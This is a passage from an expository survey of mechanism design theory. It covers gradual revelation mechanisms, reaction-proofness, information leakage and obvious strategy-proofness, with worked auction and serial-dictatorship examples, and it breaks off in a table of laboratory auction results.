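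This brings the concept close to Bayesian Nash equilibrium, which already requires optimal behaviour at every point that play reaches with positive probability. The survival of the classical conclusion is therefore not very surprising, and the theorem does not establish whether it also holds under solution concepts that restrict behaviour off path. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games*, prove a revelation principle for one of these, conditional probability perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in games where a mediator communicates with the players.

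### From ex post equilibrium to dominance

The weak-dominance test in the table is easier to satisfy than dominance itself. It compares honesty only with imitating another type, and only against opponents who act as some type throughout. Dominance must also hold against inconsistent opponents, who switch between types. Xiong calls the easier standard *weak dominance\** and uses it as an intermediate step.

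If honesty is dominant in a tree, it also meets the easier standard there. Pooling then gives $T(\theta_B) \ge L(\theta_B)$ for all of Bob's types. In the direct mechanism, this inequality is equivalent to full dominance, because Bob can only report a type and can no longer follow an inconsistent plan.

With private values, this argument yields more than the theorem requires. The inequality still follows if honesty is only an ex post equilibrium in the tree, so that Ann can rely on it only if Bob is honest too, and the social choice function is still strategy-proof. This would fail if Bob knew something about the quality of the object and the price depended on his report. Ann might be happy to pay a high price when Bob truthfully reports high quality, but regret her honesty if he has exaggerated. Private values exclude this case because Ann cares only about the outcome Bob's report leads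 to, not whether the report is true.

### Keeping the reports secret

The comparison between a tree and a direct mechanism assumes that the designer controls what agents learn. Häfner, Pycia and Zeng (2025), in *Mechanism Design with Information Leakage*, drop this assumption. In their model, the designer chooses the game, but some players may see others' moves at the same stage before choosing their own. Examples include online bidders who intercept their rivals' bids and traders with faster connections to an exchange.

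Suppose Ann and Bob are in a first-price auction and normally bid half their values. Ann's value is 0.8 and Bob's is 0.5, so Ann would win with a bid of 0.4. If Bob sees her bid before he bids, he can bid 0.41 and win, although he values the object less.

Without leakage, the first-price auction is strategically equivalent to a Dutch auction, in which the price falls until someone accepts it. Under leakage they can differ. When the price has fallen to $p \le \tfrac12$ and nobody has accepted, Ann knows only that Bob's value is at most $2p$. If her value is $v$ and she plans to accept at a lower price $b$, she wins with probability $b/p$ and expects

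$$(v - b)\,\frac{b}{p},$$

which is still largest at $b = v/2$. Her information changes her chance of winning but not her best plan.

An equilibrium is *leakage-proof* if nobody's actions depend on leaked information. Häfner and colleagues show that, once the designer prunes unused branches, a game can deliver given expected payoffs under every possible pattern of leaks only if it has a leakage-proof equilibrium. A Dutch auction has one if the designer lets only one bidder act at a time, but a first-price auction need not have one. So one simultaneous report is enough for a Bayesian designer only if she can keep the reports secret.

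Making truthful reporting a dominant strategy would also solve the problem, but it can reduce the seller's revenue. When a seller has several identical units and bidders want more than one, leakage-proof mechanisms sometimes earn more than any dominant-strategy mechanism.

### Standards that do not pool

Obvious dominance compares the worst outcome of honesty with the best outcome of a deviation, so honesty passes on $C$ if $\min_C T \ge \max_C L$. Suppose honesty and the best deviation both yield 0 in one cell, while in the other honesty yields 5 and the best deviation yields 4. Honesty passes in each cell but fails on their union, where its worst outcome is 0 and the best outcome of deviating is 4. Obvious dominance is therefore not additive, and a tree that reveals the cell to Ann can succeed where the direct mechanism fails.

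Ann could avoid this failure by first seeing that honesty is at least as good in each cell, then concluding that it is at least as good overall. This inference is the sure-thing principle from Savage's theory of choice. *Generalizing Obvious Dominance using the Sure-thing Principle* (Chew and Wang, 2022) defines a family of solution concepts in which players can reason this way to a limited degree, measured by a number $k$. In the paper's application to voting, a designer can implement more rules when $k$ is higher.

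Additivity can also fail because people distort probabilities. Suppose Bob's type is in one of two cells, and is in the first with probability 0.25. In the first cell, honesty gives Ann 3 for certain, and a lie gives her 4 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing. In the second, she gets nothing either way. Suppose also that she treats a probability of 0.8 as 0.6, 0.25 as 0.29, and 0.2 as 0.26. If she knows Bob's type is in the first cell, she values honesty at 3 and the lie at 2.4. If she doesn't know the cell, honesty gives her 3 with probability 0.25, which she values at 0.87, and the lie gives her 4 with probability 0.2, which she values at 1.04. She is therefore honest in a tree that reveals the cell, but not in the direct mechanism.

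Cumulative prospect theory, an exception to the classical principle, allows distortions of this kind. *Mechanism Design for Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Agents* restores the principle for Bayesian Nash equilibrium by adding a mediator who sends the agents messages before they report.

### Non-obvious manipulability

Like obvious dominance, non-obvious manipulability deals with people who find it hard to think through every contingency, but it is much more permissive. *Obvious manipulations* (Troyan and Morrill, 2020) calls a profitable lie obvious if it has a better best case or a better worst case than honesty, the two comparisons described in the previous section. Under the Boston mechanism for assigning school places, for example, a student who fears missing out on her favourite school can secure a place at her second choice by ranking it first. Manipulating deferred acceptance, by contrast,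 takes detailed knowledge of the mechanism and of other people's preferences.

For a small example, let Ann and Bob again have values of 1, 2 or 3, and give the object to the higher report, or to Ann if they tie. If Bob wins he pays Ann's report, which makes honesty dominant for him. If Ann wins she pays her own report, except that she pays nothing when Bob reports 1. A free win of this kind is what Archbold, de Keijzer and Ventre (2024), in *Willy Wonka Mechanisms*, call a golden ticket. They use golden tickets to design auctions that usually charge winners their full bids. When Ann's value is 3, her utilities are:

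| Ann's report | Bob reports 1 | Bob reports 2 | Bob reports 3 | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (honest) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Reporting 2 is never worse for Ann than reporting truthfully, and it is better if Bob reports 2. It is not an obvious manipulation, because all three of her reports have the same best and worst cases. She also has no obvious manipulation when her value is 1 or 2. But if Bob reports first and Ann hears him report 2, she gets 0 from reporting truthfully and 1 from reporting 2. Reporting 2 is then an obvious manipulation, so disclosing Bob's report again adds a constraint.

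Troyan and Morrill defined this standard for direct mechanisms. Archbold and colleagues extended it to trees and, using that extension, proved in 2023 that direct mechanisms suffice for *single-parameter* agents, so disclosure cannot help in that case. A single-parameter agent's type is a single number, and their utility from an allocation is that number times the amount they receive.

Their proof uses the amounts that an agent might receive after signalling each type. A rule is *overlapping* at a question if one can pick a possible amount for each type so that higher types never receive less. For example, if Ann might win or lose after signalling a value of 1 or 3, but always loses after signalling 2, one can pick losing for 1 and 2 and winning for 3. If she always won after signalling 1 and always lost after signalling 2, no such choice would exist. Payments that rule out obvious manipulations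 exist exactly when the rule is overlapping at every question. Moving all of an agent's questions to the start of the tree can add possible amounts for each type but cannot remove any, so the rule remains overlapping.

Archbold and colleagues also proved the result for two agents when one of them has only two possible types, whatever those types are. They left other domains open. Their 2024 paper cites the theorem only for single-parameter agents, and *Obvious Group Manipulations and Top Trading Cycles* (2026) uses the definition for direct mechanisms.

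Additivity appears to settle the remaining cases. Non-obvious manipulability is not among the six solution concepts that Xiong studies, but both of its comparisons pool. If the best case of honesty is at least as good as that of a lie in every cell, then

$$\max_{\text{all}} T \;=\; \max_{\text{cells } C}\Big(\max_C T\Big) \;\ge\; \max_{\text{cells } C}\Big(\max_C L\Big) \;=\; \max_{\text{all}} L,$$

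and the same holds for worst cases with minima in place of maxima. One can therefore group the other agents' types as in Xiong's proof, by the question at which honesty and the lie part. In each group honesty passes both comparisons, or else the outcome is the same, so it passes both in the direct mechanism. The argument treats payments as part of the outcome and carries them over unchanged. It needs neither single-parameter agents nor a limit on the number of types. It does assume that an agent who evaluates honesty expects to remain honest later, as Archbold and colleagues do when they restrict attention to consistent strategies.

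## When learning about others makes lying pay

The classical construction turns a tree into a direct mechanism, but designers often want to do the reverse and run a strategy-proof rule as an ascending auction or a series of simple choices. One reason, which Mackenzie and Zhou mention, is that people have to trust whoever processes sealed reports. Boston, for example, once got its school assignments wrong because of a coding error. But a tree also lets people react to each other, so honesty may no longer be a dominant strategy.

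### Honesty among honest people

Take any gradual revelation mechanism for a strategy-proof rule $f$, and suppose that agents have private values and that everyone except Ann is honest. Even if Ann switches between types along the way, play ends where it would have ended if she had imitated a single type, say $\hat\theta_A$, throughout. The outcome is therefore $f(\hat\theta_A, \theta_{-A})$, as in the direct mechanism. Because $f$ is strategy-proof,

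$$u_A\big(f(\theta_A, \theta_{-A}), \theta_A\big) \ \ge\ u_A\big(f(\hat\theta_A, \theta_{-A}), \theta_A\big).$$

Honesty is therefore an ex post equilibrium in every gradual tree for $f$, however much the agents see of each other's moves.

Dominance is more demanding because honesty must also be best against inconsistent plans. In such a plan, a player who has learned about Ann acts like one type after one message and like another type after a different message. *Exponential Communication Separations between Notions of Selfishness* (2020) describes two-player trees in which honesty is dominant for one player but is guaranteed to be best for the other only if the first player acts like a single type throughout.

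### A spiteful plan

Wang and Zheng give an example with three people and three items, $a$, $b$ and $c$. Under the *serial dictatorship* rule, Bob gets his favourite item, Ann gets her favourite of the other two, and Carol gets what is left. The rule is strategy-proof. In one natural tree, Bob chooses first, and then Ann, who has seen his choice, picks from the remaining two. Honesty is dominant in this tree because nobody's reaction to Bob can affect him, and Bob has already moved when Ann chooses.

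Now suppose the designer reverses the order. Ann first reports her whole ranking. Bob then learns whether she ranked $a$ first, and selects an item for himself. If both are honest, the outcome is the same as before. But Bob could plan to take $a$ if Ann ranks it first, and to take $b$ otherwise. If Ann's true ranking is $abc$, her reports have these results:

| Ann's report | Bob takes | Ann gets |
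|---|---|---|
| $abc$ (honest) | $a$ | $b$ |
| $acb$ | $a$ | $c$ |
| $bac$ | $b$ | $a$ |
| $bca$, $cab$ or $cba$ | $b$ | $c$ |

Ann gets her favourite item only by pretending to prefer $b$. Honesty is still an ex post equilibrium, but it is not dominant.

Bob's plan is bad for him, because he receives whatever he selects and will sometimes pass over his favourite. Mackenzie and Zhou analyse a version with two people and two objects, in which the person with lower priority publicly selects first. They show that every subgame perfect equilibrium, in which each player's plan is optimal from every history onwards, still gives the outcome that the rule prescribes. Ann therefore has little to fear if she is sure that Bob cares only about his own item, but a dominant strategy would be optimal for her even without that assurance.

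### Three transformations

To find out which features of a tree cause this problem, Wang and Zheng break the difference between a gradual tree and the direct mechanism into small steps. They use three transformations:

- **Splitting** adds a question at the end of play. An agent who last reported {1,2} now also says which of the two is her type, but the outcome does not depend on her answer.
- **Coalescing** merges two consecutive questions to the same agent if she learns nothing between them. Instead of first choosing {1,2} and then {1}, she chooses {1} immediately.
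- **Illuminating** divides an information set in two, so that an agent can distinguish histories that she previously could not. Her later information sets have to be divided accordingly, because she remembers what she learned.

Splitting cannot affect incentives, because nobody's payoff depends on the new answer and nobody can react to it. Coalescing changes only the time at which an agent says something. *Behavioral Equivalence of Extensive Game Structures* (2019), which studies general game trees, also classifies coalescing as an invariant transformation.

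Illuminating an agent gives her new plans, but it cannot tempt her to lie if honesty was already dominant for her. Suppose Bob can now distinguish two situations. For any given plans of the others, he reaches at most one of these situations, so his new plan ends where one of his old plans would have ended. Honesty was at least as good as every old plan. But honesty may stop being dominant for the people Bob learns about, because their moves determine which situation he finds himself in. In the Bayesian case in the previous section, by contrast, information could tempt the person who received it.

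The designer can turn any gradual tree into the direct mechanism by splitting, coalescing and *reverse* illuminating, which merges two information sets. She first splits until every end point identifies everyone's exact type. Then, until the tree is the direct mechanism, she can always coalesce two moves or merge two information sets. Each such step leaves some agent with fewer information sets, so the process must end.

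In the serial dictatorship example, the designer adds questions about the rest of Bob's ranking and about Carol's ranking, merges Bob's two information sets, and moves all questions to the start. Only the merger affects incentives. If the designer reverses these changes, the harmful step is telling Bob whether Ann ranked $a$ first.

Wang and Zheng call an illumination *incentive-preserving* if the agents being observed would still want to be honest even if the newly informed agent acted as one type in one situation and as another type in the other. They first show that truth-telling is dominant in a gradual tree for a strategy-proof rule exactly when every illumination in such a chain is incentive-preserving. A designer can therefore start from the direct mechanism and test each disclosure before adding the next.

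### Reaction-proofness

The second characterisation applies directly to the finished tree. Let $i$ be an agent who learns something and $j$ an agent she learns about. Let $H^1$ and $H^2$ be two different information sets of $i$ that directly follow the same earlier information set of hers and the same answer there. (The start of the tree counts as an information set for every agent, even those with nothing to decide yet.) Since $i$ has made the same moves on both paths, only the other agents' moves can differ.

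Now fix plans $s_{-ij}$ for everyone except $i$ and $j$, and take histories $h^1 \in H^1$ and $h^2 \in H^2$ that can both occur under these plans. Let $\theta^1$ be a type profile still possible at $h^1$, and $\theta^2$ one still possible at $h^2$, such that $s_{-ij}$ allows play to reach the end points that correspond to them. The tree is *reaction-proof* if in all such cases

$$u_j\big(f(\theta^1), \theta^1_j\big) \ \ge\ u_j\big(f(\theta^2), \theta^1_j\big).$$

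The type of $i$ may differ between the two profiles, and this difference represents her reaction. The inequality means that $j$ with true type $\theta^1_j$ does not gain by acting as $\theta^2_j$, even if $i$ reacts this way.

In the example, Bob is $i$ and Ann is $j$. Bob's two information sets both follow the start of the tree, and Carol never moves. In $\theta^1$, Ann's ranking is $abc$ and Bob ranks $a$ first. In $\theta^2$, Ann's ranking is $bac$ and Bob ranks $b$ first. The inequality fails because $f(\theta^1)$ gives Ann $b$, while $f(\theta^2)$ gives her $a$, which she prefers under $abc$.

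Wang and Zheng prove that honesty is dominant in a gradual tree for a strategy-proof rule if and only if the tree is reaction-proof. If an inequality fails, $i$ can act as $\theta^1_i$ from $H^1$ onwards and as $\theta^2_i$ everywhere else, and $j$ then gains by lying.

For the other direction, suppose that Ann gains from a lie against some plans of the others, and compare the path after the truth with the path after the lie. If the others' answers on both paths could come from the same types, strategy-proofness would rule out the gain. So some other player must have given answers that no single type would give. That player followed the same plan on both paths, so she must have reached different information sets and reacted to the difference. Reaction-proofness covers the first pair of information sets at which her two paths separate.

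The plans $s_{-ij}$ matter because several people may react at once. Wang and Zheng describe four voters who rank five candidates, either from A to E or in the opposite order. A wins if all four voters report that they prefer A, B wins if three do, C if two do, D if one does, and E if none do. Suppose only voter 3 hears voter 1's report, and voter 1 prefers A. If voters 2 and 4 both report A, voter 1 gets A or B by being honest and B or C by lying. Honesty is at least as good however voter 3 reacts, and the same holds for other reports by voters 2 and 4.

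But if voter 4 also hears voter 1, voters 3 and 4 might both report the opposite of voter 1's report. Then, if voter 2 reports A, the outcome is C when voter 1 is honest and B when voter 1 lies. Voter 1 can therefore gain by lying, which was not possible with only one listener.

### When reactions come too late

Checking every combination of plans is laborious, so Wang and Zheng offer a simpler sufficient condition, *strong reaction-proofness*. Whenever $i$ can react to $j$ at a pair of histories, all outcomes that can still follow either history must be equally good for $j$, whatever her type. Together with strategy-proofness, this condition makes honesty dominant. The condition is not necessary, since honesty is dominant in the four-voter tree with one listener even though voter 1 still cares about the result after either report.

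Wang and Zheng adapted this condition from Mackenzie and Zhou, who use a stricter one for menu mechanisms. It requires $j$'s assignment to be already final at one of the two histories, even if $j$ would be indifferent between several assignments. The earlier menu example, in which Ann selects again if Bob takes the object she selected, meets this condition as long as Bob cannot see her selection. Ann can infer what he took, but she can no longer take it from him.

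Mackenzie and Zhou's stricter condition gives a stronger result. Suppose that each agent might have any strict ranking of her possible assignments, the rule is strategy-proof, and the menus are non-repeating and reaction-proof. If honest selections produce the rule's outcomes, they are everywhere-dominant, so honesty remains best even after an agent makes a mistake. Auctions do not fit the assumption about rankings, because every bidder prefers to pay less. Mackenzie and Zhou cover them by adding the missing preferences and later pruning the mechanism.

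### What an auctioneer may reveal

In the clock auction from earlier, Ann and Bob could safely hear each other's answers because Ann won as soon as Bob left, so she had no chance to react. This changes when the auctioneer breaks ties at random.

In the ascending auctions that Wang and Zheng study, all remaining bidders say at each price whether they are staying in. If two or more stay, the price rises by 1. If one stays, that bidder wins and pays the current price. If all of them leave, a randomly chosen one of them wins and pays that price. When the price reaches the highest possible value, a randomly chosen remaining bidder wins and pays it.

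Suppose Ann and Bob are the only bidders, each values the object at 1 or 2, and Bob hears whether Ann stays in at a price of 1. Ann's value is 2, and Bob plans to copy her. If she stays, he stays too, and the winner pays 2, so Ann gains 0. If she leaves, he leaves too, and she has an even chance of getting the object for 1, an expected gain of 0.5. She therefore does better by lying. Bob's plan need not be spiteful, because if his value is also 2, both of them gain from leaving early, at the seller's expense. Bob would gain even more, though, by staying in after Ann leaves.

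The auctioneer can safely publish everything that happened at earlier prices, because a bidder who left then has lost. At the current price, a bidder who has left may still win, but only if nobody stays. Wang and Zheng use this difference to design an *open-by-two* auction. Bidders answer in a fixed order. Once two have said they are staying, all answers at the current price become public. Until then, later bidders know only that at most one person has stayed.

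Honesty is a dominant strategy in this auction, but it would not be if the auctioneer revealed anything more. Suppose Bob could tell whether Ann has stayed at price $p$ or everyone before him has left. Suppose also that Ann's value is $p+1$, every other bidder leaves at or before $p$, and Bob copies Ann. If she stays, the price rises to $p+1$ and she gains nothing. If she leaves, she is one of $k$ bidders with an equal chance of winning at $p$, so her expected gain is $1/k$.

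For some rules, no disclosure is safe. Wang and Zheng show that this happens exactly when even the smallest possible disclosure is unsafe. Such a disclosure tells an agent who is still choosing between two types which of two groups the others' types belong to. No disclosure is safe in the auction with two bidders and two possible values, because Bob can learn only whether Ann's value is 1 or 2, and we have just seen that his learning this gives her a reason to lie.

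### Trading without being watched

Top trading cycles gives the designer more freedom. In Chew and Wang's procedure, owners narrow down their favourite object in steps. Wang and Zheng extend this procedure to *hierarchical exchange rules*, under which other people inherit an owner's remaining objects after she leaves. Each person sees only the options open to her. If Ann says that Bob owns her favourite, her answer can change the questions others get only if it helps to complete a cycle. Others can therefore react to her only once she has left with an object, so honesty is a dominant strategy.

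In Mackenzie and Zhou's menu version, nobody sees anyone else's selection, but the order of questions still matters. Honesty is safe if the designer always questions the person with the lowest number who has not yet selected anything or whose last selection is no longer available. Under other orders, Ann's selection might determine whether Bob's turn comes before or after some objects have left the market. Bob could then infer something about her selection from his menu while she is still waiting for an object.

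### Before replacing a direct mechanism

A designer should therefore trace what people can infer as well as what she tells them, because a missing menu item or an unexpectedly late turn can be as informative as an announcement. Wherever Bob can learn something about Ann, the designer should check whether he, possibly together with others, can still affect Ann's result. If he can, the designer needs to compare the outcomes as above. If honesty fails the comparison, she can hide the information or, as in the serial dictatorship, let Bob choose first. Hiding information never stops an honest strategy from being dominant, because it only removes plans available to the other agents.

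She should also consider whether she needs dominance. For some rules, dominance requires exponentially more communication than an ex post equilibrium, but an ex post equilibrium offers no protection where people might retaliate or return favours. Nagel and Saitto (2025) propose an intermediate standard, *as-if dominance*, under which honesty has to be a best reply only to naive deviations by others. They use it to explain eBay's auction format.

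Dynamic mechanisms also take time, since people often have to wait for each other. Mackenzie and Zhou warn of bottlenecks like those in the telephone market through which clinical psychologists once found jobs. But they also cite experiments in which participants were honest more often in menu mechanisms than in direct ones, both for deferred acceptance and for top trading cycles. Obviously strategy-proof mechanisms generally did better still, but they benefit from more disclosure, not less.

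## Obvious dominance and the gradual revelation principle

A bidder can have a dominant strategy without noticing it. In a sealed-bid second-price auction, nobody gains by bidding anything other than her value, yet laboratory subjects often bid too much. They make fewer mistakes when the price rises on a clock and they only have to decide when to quit, although honest bidding leads to the same winner and price in both formats. Li (2015), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, proposed a standard stricter than dominance, which the clock auction meets and the sealed-bid auction does not. Under this standard, designers can no longer limit their search to mechanisms with one simultaneous report, but they can limit it to mechanisms in which participants truthfully reveal their information gradually.

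### A bidder with a value of 4

*Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness* illustrates the difference with an example. Suppose Ann values an object at 4 and submits a sealed bid. If she bids 4, she may lose and get 0. If she bids 6 and everyone else bids 0, she wins, pays nothing and gains 4. The best outcome of overbidding is therefore better than the worst outcome of bidding truthfully. Bidding 4 against those same rivals would also earn her 4, but to see this she has to hold the rivals' bids fixed and compare her own bids case by case.

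Now suppose Ann faces a clock that stands at 3. If she quits, she gets 0. If she stays and plans to quit at 4, she either wins at a price of at most 4 or gets 0. She does not have to compare the two choices case by case, because the worst outcome of staying with this plan is at least as good as the best outcome of quitting now. When the clock reaches 4, quitting gives her 0 and staying cannot give her more.

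To define the standard in general, take a plan $s_i$ and a deviating plan $s_i'$. An *earliest point of departure* is an information set $I$ where the two plans choose different actions and which play can reach under either of them. The plan $s_i$ is *obviously dominant* for type $\theta_i$ if, for every $s_i'$ and every such $I$,

$$\min_{h \in I,\ s_{-i}} u_i\big(g(h, s_i, s_{-i}), \theta_i\big) \ \ge\ \max_{h \in I,\ s_{-i}} u_i\big(g(h, s_i', s_{-i}), \theta_i\big),$$

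where $g(h, s)$ is the outcome when play starts at $h$ and follows the plans $s$. A mechanism is *obviously strategy-proof* if every type of every agent has an obviously dominant plan. Such a plan is also dominant in the ordinary sense. Whatever the others do, the two plans either lead to the same end point or part at some $I$, and from there $s_i$ does at least as well.

The classical construction does not preserve obvious dominance here. When the designer asks for all values at once, a single report replaces Ann's decisions on the clock, and she again compares 0 with 4. The clock therefore implements the second-price rule in obviously dominant strategies, but truth-telling in the direct mechanism does not. A designer who considered only direct mechanisms would wrongly conclude that the rule has no such implementation.

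Obvious dominance also protects against some collusion. Li shows that no group of agents can depart from obviously dominant plans in a way that makes every member strictly better off. The first member to deviate does so at a point of departure, where the best she can hope for is no better than the worst she would get by staying honest. She therefore cannot gain, whatever her partners do for her afterwards. (She might still agree if they paid her outside the mechanism.)

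### What Ann can see without matching cases

Li's behavioural interpretation concerns people who cannot reason about hypothetical cases. Suppose Ann prefers $A$ to $B$, $B$ to $C$ and $C$ to $D$, and chooses between left and right without knowing Bob's move. Left leads to $A$ or $C$, and right leads to $B$ or $D$. In one game, Bob's move determines whether Ann is choosing between $A$ and $B$ or between $C$ and $D$, so left is always better. In another, it determines whether she is choosing between $A$ and $D$ or between $C$ and $B$, so right is sometimes better. If Ann knows only which outcomes can follow each choice, she cannot tell these games apart, so she cannot tell that left is dominant in the first.

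Li calls two games *indistinguishable* for an agent if her information sets and actions correspond one to one, the same sequences of her own experiences can occur in both, and the same outcomes can follow each sequence. Li proves that a plan is obviously dominant exactly when the corresponding plan is dominant in every game indistinguishable from the actual one.

To prove this, suppose some deviation's best outcome is better than the plan's worst outcome. Then one can construct an indistinguishable game in which the others' moves lead to that worst outcome if the player follows the plan and to that best outcome if the player deviates, so the plan is not dominant in that game. Conversely, if a deviation does better than the plan in some indistinguishable game, the same two outcomes can follow the same choices in the original game, which violates the inequality above.

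A second-price auction, for example, is indistinguishable from a third-price auction. In both, a bidder either wins and pays no more than her bid, or loses and pays nothing. But in a third-price auction a bidder can gain by bidding above her value, so someone who confuses the two may reasonably overbid.

Li proves a counterpart of this theorem for designers whom agents cannot check. A designer who talks to each agent privately, and can make only promises whose breach that agent could detect, can support exactly the rules that have an obviously strategy-proof implementation. For example, a seller who alone sees the sealed bids can invent a second-highest bid just below Ann's, and Ann would then regret bidding her full value. In a clock auction, the seller can invent a rival who keeps bidding, but quitting at 4 is still Ann's best plan.

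### Gradual reports are enough

Bade and Gonczarowski prove a revelation principle for obvious dominance. A social choice function can be implemented in obviously dominant strategies if and only if truth-telling is obviously dominant in some gradual revelation mechanism that implements it.

In such a mechanism the inequality takes a simpler form. Let $\theta$ and $\theta'$ be any two type profiles that are still possible at a history $h$ where $i$ moves, and suppose that $\theta_i$ and $\theta_i'$ belong to different actions there. Truth-telling is obviously dominant exactly when, in all such cases,

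$$u_i\big(f(\theta), \theta_i\big) \ \ge\ u_i\big(f(\theta'), \theta_i\big).$$

Strategy-proofness requires this inequality only when the other agents' types are the same in both profiles. Here they may differ in any way consistent with $h$, so what the agent already knows about the others limits the profiles she has to compare.

In the earlier clock auction with values 1, 2 and 3, Ann answers at a price of 1 only after hearing that Bob has stayed in, so his value is 2 or 3. If her own value is 2, she gets 0 whether she answers honestly or leaves, so truth-telling is obviously dominant for her. In the variant where both write down their answers without hearing each other, Bob's value might also be 1. Leaving could then win Ann the object for 1, a gain of 1, while honesty could still give her 0, so truth-telling is no longer obviously dominant.

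### Converting a tree

One direction of the theorem is immediate, because a gradual revelation mechanism is a mechanism. For the other direction, Bade and Gonczarowski start from any tree with obviously dominant plans and rebuild it in steps. As an example, we can add some unnecessary moves to the serial dictatorship from the previous section, with Bob choosing first. Bob takes one of the objects $a$, $b$ and $c$, and then secretly writes down which of the other two he likes better, for the designer's records. Ann takes one of the remaining objects or leaves with nothing. Carol signs for the last object.

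**Making moves public.** The designer splits every information set into single histories, so Ann now hears what Bob wrote. If an agent could not previously distinguish the histories in $I$, the worst outcome of honesty over all of $I$ was at least as good as the best outcome of a deviation over all of $I$. At any one history $h$ in $I$,

$$\min_{h} T \ \ge\ \min_{I} T \ \ge\ \max_{I} L \ \ge\ \max_{h} L,$$

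where $T$ stands for her payoffs from honesty and $L$ for those from the deviation. The inequality therefore survives for the agent who learns more.

Obvious dominance also survives for the people she learns about, where ordinary dominance can fail. As in the previous section, Bob may react to Ann's move so that honesty leads her to a bad outcome and a lie to a good one. But his new plans only combine outcomes that were already possible, and the test for obvious dominance already compares these two outcomes, whether or not any single plan of Bob's could produce both.

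In the tree with Bob's spiteful plan, for example, honesty might give Ann $b$ and a lie might give her $a$ even while Bob heard nothing. Truth-telling was therefore not obviously dominant to begin with, so the conversion could not have started from that tree.

In an example by Mackenzie and Zhou, one decision about disclosure determines whether honest selections are everywhere-dominant or obviously dominant. Only two histories in their two-person menu mechanism could share an information set. If they do, honest selections are everywhere-dominant but not obviously dominant, because the second person might get her second choice by selecting honestly and her favourite by deviating. If the designer separates the two histories, honest selections become obviously dominant but are no longer everywhere-dominant.

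**Labelling actions.** The designer next labels each action with the types that take it. For Bob, "take $a$" becomes {$abc$, $acb$}. The tree stays the same, as do the honest moves at every history an honest agent can reach. At other histories, truth-telling may prescribe a different move from the original plan, but obvious dominance does not depend on what the plan prescribes there.

**Revealing everything once the outcome is settled.** When honest play from a certain point guarantees a type everything it cares about, the designer gives that type its own action, which leads to a copy of the branch it would have entered. For example, Bob announces {$abc$} or {$acb$} instead of saying "$a$", and gets $a$ either way.

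This creates two new possible deviations, neither of which is profitable. The type with the new action gains nothing by entering its old branch instead. Truthful play was obviously dominant at every later point in that branch, so the branch contains nothing better for this type than the outcome it is already sure of. Another type gains nothing by taking the new action to receive that outcome. If this other type used to enter the same branch, the two types either separated at some later point, where truthful play was at least as good for it as imitating the first type, or reached the same end point. If it used to enter a different branch, it could already have deviated to this one, and truthful play was at least as good.

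The argument about other types holds only after the designer has removed from the copy all moves that do not belong to the type it was made for. Until then, another type could enter the copy and continue honestly there, and the best outcome of doing so might be better than the worst outcome of continuing honestly in the original branch. Bade and Gonczarowski state that truth-telling is obviously dominant even before this removal, but this is not true in general. The theorem still holds because their next step removes these moves.

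The designer prunes the tree as described earlier. Ann can no longer go home with nothing, and Bob can no longer write a note that contradicts the ranking he has announced. Pruning leaves fewer possible outcomes after each remaining action, so it cannot worsen the worst outcome of honesty or improve the best outcome of a deviation. Li proves this result separately as the *pruning principle*.

**Removing forced moves.** Bob's note and Carol's signature are now moves with only one available action. Nobody can deviate at such a move, so the designer removes both.

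**Merging consecutive moves** is the coalescing step from the previous section. If an agent used to choose between {1,2} and {3} and then between {1} and {2}, she now chooses among all three types at once. Type 1 used to rule out {3} at the first move and {2} at the second. Nobody else acts between the two moves, so she compares the same outcomes as before.

The designer cannot merge two of Ann's moves if Bob moves between them, because Ann would then have to make her second move before learning what he did. Merging a bidder's moves across those of other bidders turns a clock auction into a sealed-bid auction. Bade and Gonczarowski merge consecutive moves before they remove forced ones. However, removing one of Bob's forced moves can make two of Ann's moves consecutive, so the merging has to come last or be repeated.

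In the example, this leaves a mechanism in which Bob publicly announces his whole ranking and gets his favourite object. Ann then announces hers and gets whichever of the two remaining objects she prefers. Carol says nothing.

Bade and Gonczarowski credit public moves and type labels to Ashlagi and Gonczarowski's *Stable matching mechanisms are not obviously strategy-proof* (2015), which used them to study two-sided matching. Ashlagi and Gonczarowski also assume that each agent acts as a single type throughout. They point out that this would be a real restriction under ordinary dominance. It makes no difference under obvious dominance, because comparing truth-telling with a lie already allows the other agents' types to differ between the two cases.

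### Round tables and random rules

Under random priority, a lottery determines the order in which people choose. As Pycia and Troyan explain in *Obvious Dominance and Random Priority*, random priority is obviously strategy-proof if the lottery takes place first and people then take turns. Each person moves once and gets whatever she picks from a fixed set. The corresponding direct mechanism, in which everyone submits a ranking, is not obviously strategy-proof.

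In *A revelation principle for obviously strategy-proof implementation*, Mackenzie (2020) shows that any random rule with an obviously strategy-proof implementation also has one through a *randomized round table mechanism*. In this mechanism, the administrator first draws a game tree at random, and the agents then take turns making public announcements about their private information.

The lottery can come first because Li's definition treats chance like another player, so an obviously dominant plan has to pass the test however the chance moves turn out. If the designer fixes every chance move in advance, fewer outcomes can follow each action, so the plan still passes.

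For rules without randomness, Mackenzie weakens the assumptions about the original tree by allowing agents to forget what they knew or did and to choose their actions at random. The theorem also covers every kind of tree in which the agents' choices determine how play unfolds, including some that the usual finite model leaves out.

### The clock in the laboratory

If obvious dominance captures what people find easy, they should make fewer mistakes in obviously strategy-proof mechanisms than in other mechanisms that implement the same rule. Li tested this in 2015 with 144 participants at Ohio State University, in groups of four. Earlier comparisons of clock and sealed-bid auctions had been small. The best-known one, by Kagel, Harstad and Levin in 1987, had two groups for each format, while Li had eighteen.

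The participants bid for a money prize. Each person's value for it was the sum of a number between \$10 and \$110, common to the group, and a private number between \$0 and \$20. She knew only the sum. Half of the groups played ten rounds of a sealed-bid second-price auction, and the other half played ten rounds of a clock auction that showed how many bidders were left.

Because people might be more familiar with ascending auctions, each group then played ten rounds of an unusual variant of its format. The highest bidder won only if she beat the second-highest bid by more than a random amount $X$ of up to \$3, and she paid the second-highest bid plus $X$. Bidders did not learn $X$ until afterwards. Bidding one's value was still dominant in the sealed-bid format and obviously dominant in the ascending format.

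Finally, Li randomly assigned the same groups to play ten rounds of one of two versions of serial dictatorship over four money prizes worth at most \$1.25. In one version everyone submitted a ranking of the prizes, and in the other people took turns picking one. For the auctions, the table gives the average gap between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value. For serial dictatorship, it gives the share of games that did not end in the dominant-strategy outcome.

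| Mechanism | Rounds | Sealed bids or rankings | Clock or turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard auction | 1–5 | \$8.04 | \$3.19 |
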